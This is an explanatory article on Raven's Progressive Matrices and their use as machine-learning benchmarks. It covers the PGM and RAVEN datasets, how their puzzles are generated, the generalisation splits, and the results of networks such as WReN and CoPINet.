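# Raven's Progressive Matrices as a test of machine reasoning: the PGM and RAVEN benchmarks and how much data their solvers need

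## Raven's test and how it became a task for machines

Raven's Progressive Matrices are non-verbal intelligence tests. Each problem shows a pattern of simple geometric images with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from a handful of candidates. Psychologists have used the tests since the 1930s to estimate how well people reason about unfamiliar things. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used similar puzzles to test whether neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, can infer abstract rules from pictures. Much of that work uses two large computer-generated collections of puzzles: PGM, from *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018), and RAVEN, from *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019).

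John C. Raven devised the original test while studying with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, for research on the hereditary and environmental causes of intellectual disability. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) traces the test's design to the practical needs of that research. Raven had to test parents and children at home, at school and at work. Existing intelligence tests took hours, some subjects could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, so he needed problems that were wordless and nearly self-explanatory. The Standard Progressive Matrices came out in 1938, with 60 problems in five sets of rising difficulty. In 1947 Raven added an easier Coloured version with 36 problems, often given to children under 11, and a harder Advanced version, first drafted for the boards that selected British army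 officers.

The theory behind the test came from Raven's teacher Charles Spearman, who had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, or general intelligence, and saw two components in it, eductive ability (making sense of confusion) and reproductive ability (recalling what one has learned). Raven wrote the matrices to test eductive ability and a vocabulary test for reproductive ability. Psychologists today more often speak of fluid intelligence, a term from a rival theory by Raymond Cattell that means much the same as eductive ability.

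The evidence that the matrices measure something general comes from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, reproduce a map of ability tests based on the scores of 241 high-school students. Raven's test is near the centre with other complex reasoning tests, while simpler, more specialised tests are towards the edge. These correlations need not hold for programs. Yang and Kunda treat the validity of human intelligence tests for AI as an unresolved problem. Until it is resolved, a program's score is evidence of little more than its ability to solve these particular problems.

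### The rules inside the puzzles

Carpenter, Just and Shell, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the account of the puzzles that later generators build on. They studied the Advanced version, in which every problem is a 3×3 matrix with the bottom-right image missing and eight candidates below it. Most machine-learning work keeps this format and calls the eight given images the context panels and the eight candidates the answer panels. Five types of rule accounted for almost all the problems they examined:

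- Constant in a row: a value stays the same across a row but changes from row to row.
- Quantitative pairwise progression: a size, position or number rises or falls from each panel to the next, as when a row holds one, two and three black squares.
- Figure addition or subtraction: joining the figures in two panels, or taking one away from the other, produces the third.
- Distribution of three values: three values, such as diamond, triangle and square, each appear once in every row, in any order.
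- Distribution of two values: a figure appears in two panels of a row and is absent from the remaining one.

The last rule can also be described as the logical operation XOR, which is the name PGM uses. A figure appears in the third panel exactly when it appears in only one of the first two.

Most problems combine several rules. In one sample problem, every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, along with a dark, a striped and a clear line. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle and oblique at the bottom. The third row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the blank needs a square and, by the other two rules, a dark oblique line. A person who spots only the rule about shapes is left with three candidates.

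Twelve students talked through their reasoning on 34 of the problems while a camera tracked their eyes. They got 6% wrong when the puzzle used a single progression, 17% when it used a single addition or subtraction, and 66% when it used three separate distributions of three values. The sample was small, but the problems these students found hard were largely the ones 2,256 British adults had found hard in an earlier study (the error rates correlated at 0.91). The students found the rules one at a time, comparing neighbouring panels in pairs. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of which rules one has already found and which variation still needs explaining. A second experiment, with 45 students, supported this. Errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle that requires many nested subgoals.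 The experimenters had taught the students a strategy for the puzzle, so it required very little rule-finding.

They also wrote two programs to test their theory. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. BETTERAVEN, which kept better track of its goals and had one more type of rule, solved 32. Both programs worked from symbolic descriptions that people had prepared by hand ("a square, a line, striped") rather than from pictures, and both had the possible rules built in, so they only had to identify which ones applied. Later neural networks start from the pixels and, in the basic set-up, are not given the rules.

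### Why the answer is 4

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, give a puzzle in which only the number of circles in each panel matters:

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 2 | ? |

Row 1 fits two rules, progression (the numbers go up by one each time) and addition (the first two numbers add up to the third). Row 2 rules out progression because its steps are unequal (one, then two), but it fits addition because 2 + 3 = 5. Only addition fits both complete rows, and no rule works down the columns. Adding the first two numbers in the third row gives 2 + 2 = 4.

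Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* that this addition of counts is not on the 1990 list. Carpenter, Just and Shell used addition to mean joining figures, and RAVEN introduced arithmetic.

The puzzle also has a catch. "Twice the second number, minus one" fits both complete rows too: it gives 3 for the first and 5 for the second. For the third row it gives 3. "Twice the first number, plus one" fits just as well and gives 5. In fact, if *x* and *y* are the first two numbers in a row, then for any whole number *a* the rule

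third = *a*·*x* + (2 − *a*)·*y* + (*a* − 1)

is true of rows 1 and 2, and it puts *a* + 3 in the blank. Choose *a* to suit, and any answer has a rule behind it. The answer 4 comes from *a* = 1, where the formula shrinks to *x* + *y*.

The right answer must fit every row, but that alone does not identify it. Barrett and colleagues write that one could in principle find a reason for any of the candidates, and that the right one tends to have the simplest justification. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, call this Occam's razor, meaning that the answer should follow from the smallest set of rules that accounts for the panels.

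A program that generates puzzles needs a more definite standard than a human test-taker's sense of what is simple. *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Wang and Su, 2015) supplied one, which considers only the rules that both the first and second rows satisfy. A puzzle is well formed if there is at least one such rule, if exactly one answer panel satisfies all of them, and if overlooking any one of them would leave more than one possible answer. This definition relies on a fixed list of permitted rules, which replaces the test-taker's judgment of which rules are simple enough to count. RAVEN's list has four rules (constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three values), and only arithmetic fits both rows of the circle puzzle. "Twice the second, minus one" is excluded because it is not on the list. A solver that does well on generated puzzles has therefore matched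 the standard of simplicity built into the generator, and may or may not be good at finding rules in general.

### From sixteen images to one score per answer

A network takes the whole puzzle as sixteen images, eight context panels and eight answer panels. In PGM each is a grid of 80 by 80 grey pixels. The output is one number per answer panel, a score $s_k$ for panel $k$, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities that add up to one:

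$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_8}}$$

The panel with the highest probability counts as the network's answer. Some networks process all sixteen images together. Others take the context with one answer panel at a time and score each of the eight separately. Random guessing is right one time in eight, so the baseline for puzzles of this format is 12.5%.

Training requires puzzles with known answers. For each puzzle, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct panel. A network that gives all eight panels equal probability has a loss of about 2.08, and one that gives the correct panel 90% has a loss of about 0.11. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. The label gives only the position of the correct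 panel, so the network learns about shapes, rows or progressions only if doing so lowers the loss, and it may instead learn anything else that lowers it.

Researchers divide their puzzles into three sets so that a network cannot score well by memorising. They use only the training set to adjust the network's weights, and consult the validation set when they choose settings or decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end and report the network's accuracy on it.

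Doing well on new puzzles is called generalisation, and it has a weaker and a stronger kind. In the weaker kind, the training and test puzzles come from the same distribution, meaning that one process generates both and the same rules, attributes and values occur equally often in each. Only the particular puzzles are new. In the stronger kind, the test puzzles differ systematically from the training puzzles. Barrett and colleagues give the example of "steadily increasing". A network can be trained on puzzles where the number or size of the shapes increases, then tested on puzzles where the colour gets darker. A network that passes has learned something about increase in general, whereas one trained and tested only on increasing numbers and sizes could pass by learning something much narrower.

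The distinction matters more for networks than for people, because people normally take Raven's test without practice. Carpenter, Just and Shell define the ability it tests as reasoning about new information without much help from earlier learning, and they expected that extensive practice would make keeping track of goals routine and the problems easier. Barrett and colleagues likewise note that people who prepare too much can learn tricks that work only on this test, so their scores no longer measure what they should. By that standard, every network trained on these puzzles has prepared far too much. Barrett and colleagues still think the puzzles are worth using, provided that researchers control exactly how the test puzzles differ from the training ones.

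### Why researchers generate their puzzles

Raven's own puzzles are too few for this kind of training. The Standard, Coloured and Advanced tests contain 60, 36 and 48 problems, some of them shared between tests, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk doubt that the standard set would be enough for even simple statistical models. Writing more by hand is slow, and Yang and colleagues report that up to half of hand-made test items can fail the checks that come before use. They also describe an early workaround from 1986, in which the psychologists Hornke and Habon had university students produce 648 matrices by following a fixed procedure with a few options at each step.

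Software later began to generate matrix puzzles, at first for testing people. The program behind the Sandia matrices of 2010 recombined the shapes, transformations and logical rules of the Standard test. Its developers tested 840 of the puzzles on people and found them about as hard as Raven's, although those with many rules tended to be harder.

Wang and Su set out to generate puzzles like those in the Advanced test. Their generator uses three abstract kinds of relation rather than copying individual rules. In a unary relation, each panel determines the next, as in a progression. In a binary relation, two panels determine the third. In a ternary relation, the three panels together make up a fixed set, as in a distribution of three values. The generator took under four milliseconds on average to produce a puzzle. In a study with 24 volunteers from their university, error rates on the generated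 puzzles and on Raven's own were statistically equivalent. For the hardest puzzles, those with three rules, this finding is weaker than it sounds, because the criterion for equivalence allowed a difference in error rate of up to about 0.24. The generator also could not produce some of the transformations in Raven's problems. PGM's designers based their approach on this generator, and RAVEN adopted its method of making wrong answers, which turned out to reveal the right ones.

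Because puzzles were now so easy to generate, training a network became practical. Hoshen and Werman (2017), in *The IQ of Neural Networks*, trained one on a simpler task, completing a single row. Their program drew a shape, applied a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size to get the second image, and applied it again to get the answer. A small network with four layers of image filters took the two images and four candidate answers as input and returned a probability for each candidate. After training on 100,000 generated images, it chose correctly 92.8% of the time on a test set that mixed all six types of transformation, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained on a single type scored between 91.4% for counting shapes and 100% for size, reflection and addition.

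These scores are high, but the test questions were made the same way as the training questions, so they show the weaker kind of generalisation. Each question also has only one row, so the network never has to find what several rows have in common or use a second row to rule out a rival explanation, as the circle puzzle required. When Barrett and colleagues tried a network of the same type on full 3×3 matrices, it did only slightly better than a network that had never been shown the matrix.

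## PGM: 1.2 million generated puzzles and eight tests of generalisation

That small network's poor result on full matrices comes from the experiments with which Barrett and four colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices). They wanted to know whether networks could solve hard matrix puzzles at all, given plenty of examples, and whether what the networks learned would carry over to puzzles that differed from the training puzzles in a known way. To control those differences, they needed to know exactly which rules each puzzle contained, so their generator chooses the rules first and then draws the images.

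### How the generator builds a puzzle

The generator builds puzzles from triples of a relation, an object type and an attribute. In a puzzle with the triple [progression, shape, colour], the colour of the shapes changes step by step from panel to panel. All colours in PGM are shades of grey.

Panels can contain two types of object, shapes and lines. Shapes sit on a grid of nine positions. Lines span the whole panel behind the shapes and come in six types, such as a vertical, a diagonal or a large diamond.

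PGM uses five relations. In a progression, a value rises along the row or column. In a consistent union, every row contains the same set of values, such as circle, square and triangle, in any order, much like the distribution of three values on the 1990 list. In XOR, OR and AND, the first two panels determine the third. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) gives an example in which the first panel contains squares and triangles and the second contains only triangles. The third panel then contains only squares under XOR, both shapes under OR, and only triangles under AND.

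Five relations, two object types and five attributes could make 50 triples, but PGM uses only 29. Lines have no size, number or position, and Barrett and colleagues left out combinations that make little sense, such as a progression on line type.

| Object and attribute | Possible values | Permitted relations | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape size | 10 sizes | all five | 5 |
| Shape colour | 10 greys | all five | 5 |
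| Shape type | 7, from circle to star | all five | 5 |
| Shape position | 9 places | XOR, OR, AND | 3 |
| Shape number | 0 to 9 | progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Line colour | 10 greys | all five | 5 |
| Line type | 6 | all except progression | 4 |

The generator picks between one and four triples at random for each puzzle. It never combines a rule on number with a rule on position, because moving shapes in and out of positions also changes how many there are. Puzzles have 1.37 rules on average, according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, so well over half have just one. Suppose the generator has picked only [progression, shape, colour].

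Each rule runs either along the rows or down the columns. Yang and colleagues include the choice of direction in their reconstruction of the process, which they based on the 2018 paper and the puzzles themselves because DeepMind had not released the generator. In our example, the rule runs along the rows.

The generator then chooses the values, which here are greys that get lighter along each row. If the ten greys are numbered from 1 (darkest) to 10 (lightest), the first row might be 4, 5, 6, the second 1, 2, 3 and the third 7, 8, 9.

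That leaves the attributes that no rule governs. The generator can hold them constant across the matrix, or it can let them vary at random, provided that the variation does not happen to form another rule. Barrett and colleagues call this random variation distraction, and it is common in Raven's harder problems too. Here the number and type of the shapes vary, while their size stays the same:

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
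|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 circles, grey 4 | 5 stars, grey 5 | 1 square, grey 6 |
| Row 2 | 4 hexagons, grey 1 | 4 circles, grey 2 | 7 triangles, grey 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 squares, grey 7 | 6 stars, grey 8 | ? |

Finally, the generator draws the panels as images. Any panel whose shapes have grey 9 is a correct answer, so five pentagons would be right in grey 9 but wrong in grey 3. A solver has to discover that the grey matters and the number and type of shapes do not.

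The 2018 paper requires only that the values strictly increase, so grey 10 would also fit. The puzzle would then have a unique answer only if no other answer panel were lighter than grey 8. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture* describes PGM's progressions as going up by exactly one step, which leaves only grey 9.

### Eight ways to divide the puzzles

PGM consists of eight datasets, which Barrett and colleagues call regimes and most later papers call splits. Each has 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles, for a total of about 11.4 million puzzles across the eight. The splits take up about 320 gigabytes in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk observe that this size often keeps researchers from evaluating several models on PGM.

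In every split, the validation puzzles come from the same distribution as the training puzzles. In every split except the neutral one, the test puzzles contain something absent from the training puzzles. Each network therefore gets one score for new puzzles of a familiar kind and another for puzzles of an unfamiliar kind.

| Split | What training leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing except the particular test puzzles | Both sets contain progressions in the grey of shapes |
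| Interpolation | Every other value of colour and size | The test uses the greys that lie between the training greys |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the colour and size values | Training uses the five darker greys, the test the five lighter ones |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | Training has rules on shape size and rules on line colour, but never both in one puzzle |
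| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | Training has [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type], but never together |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples | Training has progressions in number and XOR on size, but no progression in size |
| Held-out line-type | All 4 triples on line type | Rules on line type appear only in the test |
| Held-out shape-colour | All 5 triples on shape colour | The puzzle built above could appear only in the test |

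(Barrett and colleagues chose the withheld triples and pairs of triples at random, so the examples in those rows are only illustrations.)

The 29 permitted triples form 406 pairs. Number and position cannot be combined, which rules out six pairs (two number triples times three position triples) and leaves 400. If shape colour and line colour count as different attributes, there are seven attributes, which form 21 pairs, or 20 without the pairing of number and position. The seven held-out triples include exactly one for each of these seven attributes.

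The 2018 paper's line on the held-out attribute pairs reads as if the training puzzles contained both members of a withheld pair. The TensorFlow catalogue has "or" where the paper has "and". The designers must have meant "or", since otherwise the pairs in the test would not be new.

The splits differ in how far a solver has to go beyond its training. In the two pair splits, every rule in the test is familiar and only the combination is new. In the held-out triples split, the solver has seen the relation and the attribute separately and has to put them together. In the held-out shape-colour split, it has never seen any rule on the colour of shapes. The split's definition also allows shape colour to vary as a distractor during training, so a network could lower its loss by learning to ignore the attribute that every test puzzle depends on.

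In *Generalization and Knowledge Transfer in Abstract Visual Reasoning Models*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) copied this idea by building a benchmark with four such splits from a corrected version of RAVEN, which has none of its own.

### A network that compares panels in pairs

Barrett and colleagues tested several standard networks and one that they designed for the task, the Wild Relation Network, or WReN. The name honours Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. WReN puts one answer panel into the gap at a time and scores the completed matrix:

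1. A small image-processing network turns each of the nine panels into a vector, here a list of 256 numbers, that includes a tag for the panel's place in the matrix.
2. Another small network, *g*, takes the panels two at a time and produces a vector for each pair.
3. WReN adds up the vectors for all the pairs.
4. A last network, *f*, turns the sum into a single number, the score of that answer panel.

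WReN repeats this for all eight answer panels. In symbols, the score of answer panel $k$ is

$$s_k = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} g(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

where $v_1$ to $v_8$ are the vectors of the context panels and $v_9$ is the vector of answer panel $k$. As written, the sum has 81 terms, because each of the nine panels pairs with all nine, itself included. Of these, 64 involve only context panels and are the same for every answer. The sums for two different answers therefore differ only in the 17 pairs that include the answer panel.

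Because the same *g* handles every pair, once it learns to detect that one panel is a shade lighter than another, it can do so anywhere in the matrix. The drawback is that PGM's rules relate three panels, and *g* receives only two at a time. Checking an XOR requires combining the first two panels and comparing the result with the third, but *f* has to work out any such three-panel relation from a sum over pairs. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, consider this single round of pairwise comparison one reason for WReN's limited results.

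### Results on familiar kinds of puzzle

These are the test scores on the neutral split:

| Network | How it processes a puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WReN | One answer panel at a time, comparing panels in pairs | 62.6% |
| Wild-ResNet | One answer panel at a time, with a deep image network | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | All sixteen panels at once, with a deep image network | 42.0% |
| LSTM | One panel after another, with a running memory | 35.8% |
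| CNN-MLP | All sixteen panels at once, with a four-layer image network | 33.0% |
| Context-blind ResNet-50 | The eight answer panels only | 22.4% |

The last network is a control. It never receives the matrix, so it would score about 12.5% if the answer panels held no clues to which one was correct. It scored 22.4%, so the panels do hold some clues, and the other scores should be compared with 22.4% rather than 12.5%. Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, got 18.64% when they repeated the test. They consider a score slightly above chance an acceptable trade-off, since wrong answers that have nothing in common with the right one would be too easy to rule out. The strength of the clues also varies by rule. In puzzles with a single rule, the context-blind network scored 30.1% when the rule was OR but only 15.7% when it was a progression.

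WReN's lead may come from scoring each answer separately, from comparing pairs of panels, or from both. Wild-ResNet also scores answers separately but does not compare pairs. It did 6 points better than the ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.6 points worse than WReN, so most of the advantage seems to come from comparing panels, although the networks differ in other ways.

WReN was much more accurate on some rules than on others. In puzzles with one rule, it scored 80.1% when the rule was about the number of shapes and 26.4% when it was about their size. It did better on rules about lines (78.3%) than on rules about shapes (46.2%), and better on OR (64.7%) than on XOR (53.2%). Accuracy fell from 68.5% with one rule to 51.1% with two and 44.5% with three, then rose slightly to 48.4% with four. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a fourth rule makes the puzzle more complicated but also provides more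 evidence for the right answer. A solver that misses one rule can still use the others to eliminate candidates.

WReN did much better on puzzles without distractors, scoring 78.3%. The scores above are all for puzzles that include them. Much of its trouble was therefore in deciding which changes to ignore, which people also have to do in Raven's harder problems.

WReN's original score was partly a result of how it was trained. Jahrens and Martinetz raised its accuracy on the neutral split from 62.6% to 82.3% by changing a single part of the training. They replaced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network while it learns, with a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation). Both are standard ways to stop a network from memorising its training data.

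The network's weaknesses also changed. Barrett and colleagues had attributed the low score on size to difficulty in seeing small differences, but with the new training the same kind of network got 77.7% on single-rule size puzzles. XOR improved less, to 69.2%, and became the hardest relation by a wide margin, as one would expect if pairwise comparison is a poor fit for it. Nobody retrained the other networks in the table this way, so the 2018 ranking is weaker evidence about architectures than it looks. Jahrens and Martinetz later reached 98.0% by adding more rounds of comparison and making other changes.

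### Results on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle

Barrett and colleagues then trained WReN separately on each of the eight splits. The table also gives the context-blind network's test score for comparison.

| Split | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Drop (points) | Context-blind, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 | 22.4% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 | 18.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 | 12.7% |
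| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 | 15.0% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 | 11.6% |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 | 14.1% |

Test scores can't be compared directly across splits, because the splits contain different mixtures of puzzles, and some mixtures are easier whether or not anything is new. WReN's higher score on interpolation (64.4%) than on the neutral split (62.6%) therefore doesn't show that interpolation is easier for it. In the interpolation and extrapolation splits, colour and size have only half as many values, which simplifies the puzzles and explains the high validation scores. In the two pair splits, every puzzle has at least two rules, and WReN scored lower on such puzzles even in the neutral split.

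The drop from validation to test is a better measure, because it compares the same trained network on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. It doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, though, because the two sets can also differ in difficulty. In the held-out shape-colour split, every test puzzle has a rule on shape colour, while no validation puzzle does. On the neutral split, where nothing was withheld, WReN scored about ten points lower on single-rule colour puzzles than on single-rule puzzles in general. Harder questions could therefore account for some of the 46.6-point drop, but a difference of about ten points does not explain a score of exactly one in eight.

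WReN scored best when the test used values between those it had trained on, or familiar rules in new combinations. Its scores on the two pair splits, 27.2% and 41.9%, are far above those of the context-blind network, so it was using information from the matrix. Barrett and colleagues infer that WReN had not simply memorised each combination of triples as a separate kind of puzzle. That seems right, although a loss of about 20 points means that it still had difficulty combining familiar rules.

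The line-type and shape-colour splits test familiar relations on an attribute that never followed a rule in training. On both, WReN only matched the scores of a network that is not given the matrix. The held-out triples split departs less from the training puzzles, because each attribute still follows other relations in training, but WReN scored only 19.0%.

Even that figure may overstate how well the network generalises. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, object that the test puzzles in this split can combine an unseen rule with familiar ones. A network could use the familiar rules to eliminate some of the answers and guess among the rest, without applying the unseen rule.

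Extrapolation produced the largest drop, which is harder to interpret because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network failed at perception or at reasoning. Barrett and colleagues suspect perception, because these puzzles have the same abstract structure as those in the interpolation split, where WReN did well. A network trained only on dark shapes may not detect the differences between light ones, and so may never get to the point of applying a rule. The improved network of Jahrens and Martinetz encoded grey levels in a way that made them easier to tell apart, and it still scored only 14.9% on this split. This is not strong evidence against the perceptual explanation, however, because they had tuned the network for the neutral split.

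### Giving the network the rules as well as the answers

Barrett and colleagues also gave WReN the reason for each right answer during training. Each puzzle has a twelve-digit label, with one digit for each object type, attribute and relation, in this order: shape, line, colour, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND, consistent union. A 1 means the item is part of a rule in the puzzle. The puzzle built above has the single triple [progression, shape, colour], so its label is 101000010000.

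WReN had to predict these digits in addition to choosing an answer. The training program minimised a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta-target}}$$

where the first term is the usual loss for the answer, the second is the loss for the rule label, and $\beta$ sets how much the label counts. In the reported experiments $\beta$ was 10. At test time the network received only the images, as before.

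When a puzzle has several triples, its label has a 1 wherever any of them does, so the label doesn't record which relation applies to which attribute. For example, a puzzle with a progression in shape colour and an XOR on shape size has the same label as one with an XOR on shape colour and a progression in shape size. The label also omits whether a rule runs along the rows or down the columns.

| Split | Test, without labels | Test, with labels | Validation, with labels |
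|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 67.4% | 92.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 51.7% | 73.4% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 56.3% | 74.5% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 20.1% | 80.0% |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4% | 16.4% | 78.1% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 15.5% | 93.6% |

Labels greatly improved accuracy on the neutral split and on the two splits that combine familiar rules in new ways. On one of these, held-out attribute pairs, accuracy almost doubled. This pattern fits Barrett and colleagues' proposal that having to report rules as separate symbols encourages a network to represent them separately, which makes them easier to recombine.

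Training with labels barely changed WReN's test accuracy on the four hardest splits, and lowered it on extrapolation. Validation accuracy on the same splits rose by between 17 and 26 points. WReN became very good at the kinds of puzzle it had trained on but stayed near chance on the others, so the gap between validation and test accuracy on extrapolation grew from 52.1 points to 78.1. Someone who looked only at validation accuracy would have thought that labels had brought the network close to solving the task.

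The predicted labels also gave some evidence of whether WReN used the rules to find its answers. On the neutral split it chose the correct answer 87.4% of the time when its predicted label was correct and 34.8% of the time when the label was wrong. The gap was largest for the relation, with 86.8% accuracy when WReN identified it correctly and 32.1% when it did not. For the object type the gap was much smaller (78.2% against 62.2%). A network that used the rules would be expected to show this pattern, but it is only a correlation, and it could also arise if the rule and the answer were both easier to find in some puzzles than in others.

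### Why there is no human score for PGM

Barrett and colleagues concluded that, with important caveats, neural networks can learn to infer abstract rules from pixels and apply them to new puzzles. In their blog post, they add that broad claims about whether networks generalise are probably unhelpful, because the same network did well on some splits and very poorly on others.

DeepMind's researchers did not publish a human baseline, which they said would be misleading because people bring a lifetime of experience to Raven's test. The blog post points out that someone may know about progressions from watching plants grow or a bank balance accumulate interest. The test measures whether people can apply such knowledge to an unfamiliar task. WReN was trained only on puzzles, over a million of them, made from the same few ingredients. The researchers could not give a network the equivalent of everyday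 human experience, so they measured a much narrower transfer, from one set of matrix puzzles to another.

They did try some puzzles on people informally. Those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often got every question wrong. The paper's 18 sample puzzles use only four greys and sizes instead of ten so that readers can tell them apart. Yang and colleagues think results like these suggest that PGM would make a poor intelligence test, since it would separate practised people from unpractised ones but give little information about anyone in between.

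Without a proper human study, we can only make educated guesses about how people would do on the eight splits. Barrett and colleagues think, very plausibly, that someone who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it for the colour of shapes, where WReN's accuracy fell to chance. They also concede that someone who had mastered XOR for colours might be unsure what it means for sizes.

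Shang and colleagues think the lack of human data makes the networks' scores hard to interpret, so they collected some on a simpler task. They showed people one row of three panels and asked which of two other rows followed the same rule. Each row had only one rule, so solvers could not rely on other, familiar rules. Twenty-five people recruited online got 73% right, where guessing would give 50%. On rules withheld from its training, WReN did better than guessing but worse than two of the three other networks in the study. The best of these, a later design called the Scattering Compositional Learner, matched the human average almost exactly on the same questions. It had trained on 35 of the 40 rules, using examples drawn from a collection of 400,000 labelled rows, whereas the people had no training on the rules.

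## RAVEN: how the answer choices gave the answer away, and the repair

RAVEN's designers published a human score of 84.4% when they released the benchmark in 2019. By early 2020, two papers had reported networks that beat it. Later that year, two research groups independently found that a network could answer most RAVEN problems correctly without seeing the matrix, and each group created new wrong answer choices to fix the problem.

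### Seven layouts, with four or eight rules

RAVEN stands for Relational and Analogical Visual rEasoNing, a name that also honours John Raven. It has 70,000 puzzles, 10,000 in each of seven layouts. The standard division uses 42,000 for training and 14,000 each for validation and testing, so the training set is about 29 times smaller than a PGM split's.

The generator works from an image grammar, which describes a picture as a tree of parts. Yang and Kunda, who studied the source code, list five levels: the scene, its structure, the components of that structure, the layout of each component, and the individual shapes. The layout level holds the number and position of the shapes, and the lowest level holds their type, size and colour. A triangle with a small square inside it, for example, has two components, one for the triangle and one for the square. The grammar could generate new arrangements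 at random, but RAVEN's programmers fixed seven in the code:

| Layout | Contents of a panel | Rules | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | One shape in the middle | 4 | 95.45% |
| 2×2Grid | Up to four shapes in a grid | 4 | 81.82% |
| 3×3Grid | Up to nine shapes in a grid | 4 | 79.55% |
| Left-Right | Two shapes side by side | 8 | 86.36% |
| Up-Down | Two shapes, one above the other | 8 | 81.81% |
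| Out-InCenter | One shape inside another | 8 | 86.36% |
| Out-InGrid | A small grid of shapes inside a larger shape | 8 | 81.81% |

Every component has four rules, one on number or position and one each on type, size and colour. Each rule is a constant, a progression, arithmetic or a distribution of three values. For position, arithmetic means combining the occupied places of two panels or subtracting one set of places from the other. All the rules run along the rows, whereas PGM's can also run down the columns. The angle of the shapes and their uniformity (whether the shapes in a component have to look alike) serve as distractors.

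Three of the layouts have one component and four have two, so the average puzzle has (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 6.29 rules, compared with 1.37 in PGM. These figures exaggerate the difference, because "constant" is a rule in RAVEN but not in PGM. In a layout such as Center, which always has one shape in the same place, the rule on number or position must be constant. Małkiński and Mańdziuk show a RAVEN puzzle in which every row has the same three types of shape, the shapes in a row are all the same size, and the colour value of the third panel is the sum of the values in the first two. In PGM's terms that puzzle would have two rules, since the size stays constant.

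The human average of 84.41% probably comes from a small study. All seven layout scores are multiples of 1/44 (95.45% is 42 out of 44, and 79.55% is 35 out of 44), which suggests 44 answers per layout, or 308 in total. If so, the average has a margin of error of at least four points either way. Later papers still treat it as a fixed threshold for models to pass, and they don't always quote it correctly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which tests language models on 140 RAVEN puzzles, gives the human average as 81.4%.

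### CoPINet, a network that compares the answers

The first networks did badly on RAVEN. WReN, the best of the 2018 networks on PGM, scored 14.7%, barely above guessing. A ResNet scored 53.4%, or 59.6% with an added module that used RAVEN's description of each puzzle's structure. Then Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, reported 91.4% for CoPINet (Contrastive Perceptual Inference network), which was trained on only the images and the position of the right answer.

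Psychologists have found that people learn a new concept more easily when they can compare contrasting cases, and CoPINet builds this kind of comparison into a network. It completes the matrix with each of the eight answers in turn and computes a set of features, $F_k$, for the matrix with answer $k$. A contrast module then subtracts what the eight completed matrices have in common:

$$\text{Contrast}(F_k) = F_k - h\left(\sum_{j=1}^{8} F_j\right)$$

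Here $h$ is a small learned transformation that summarises the common features. The network repeats this step several times and turns what remains into a score for each answer. It also has a branch that predicts a rule for each attribute from the matrix alone. Training the network to minimise its loss raises the score of the right answer and lowers the other seven.

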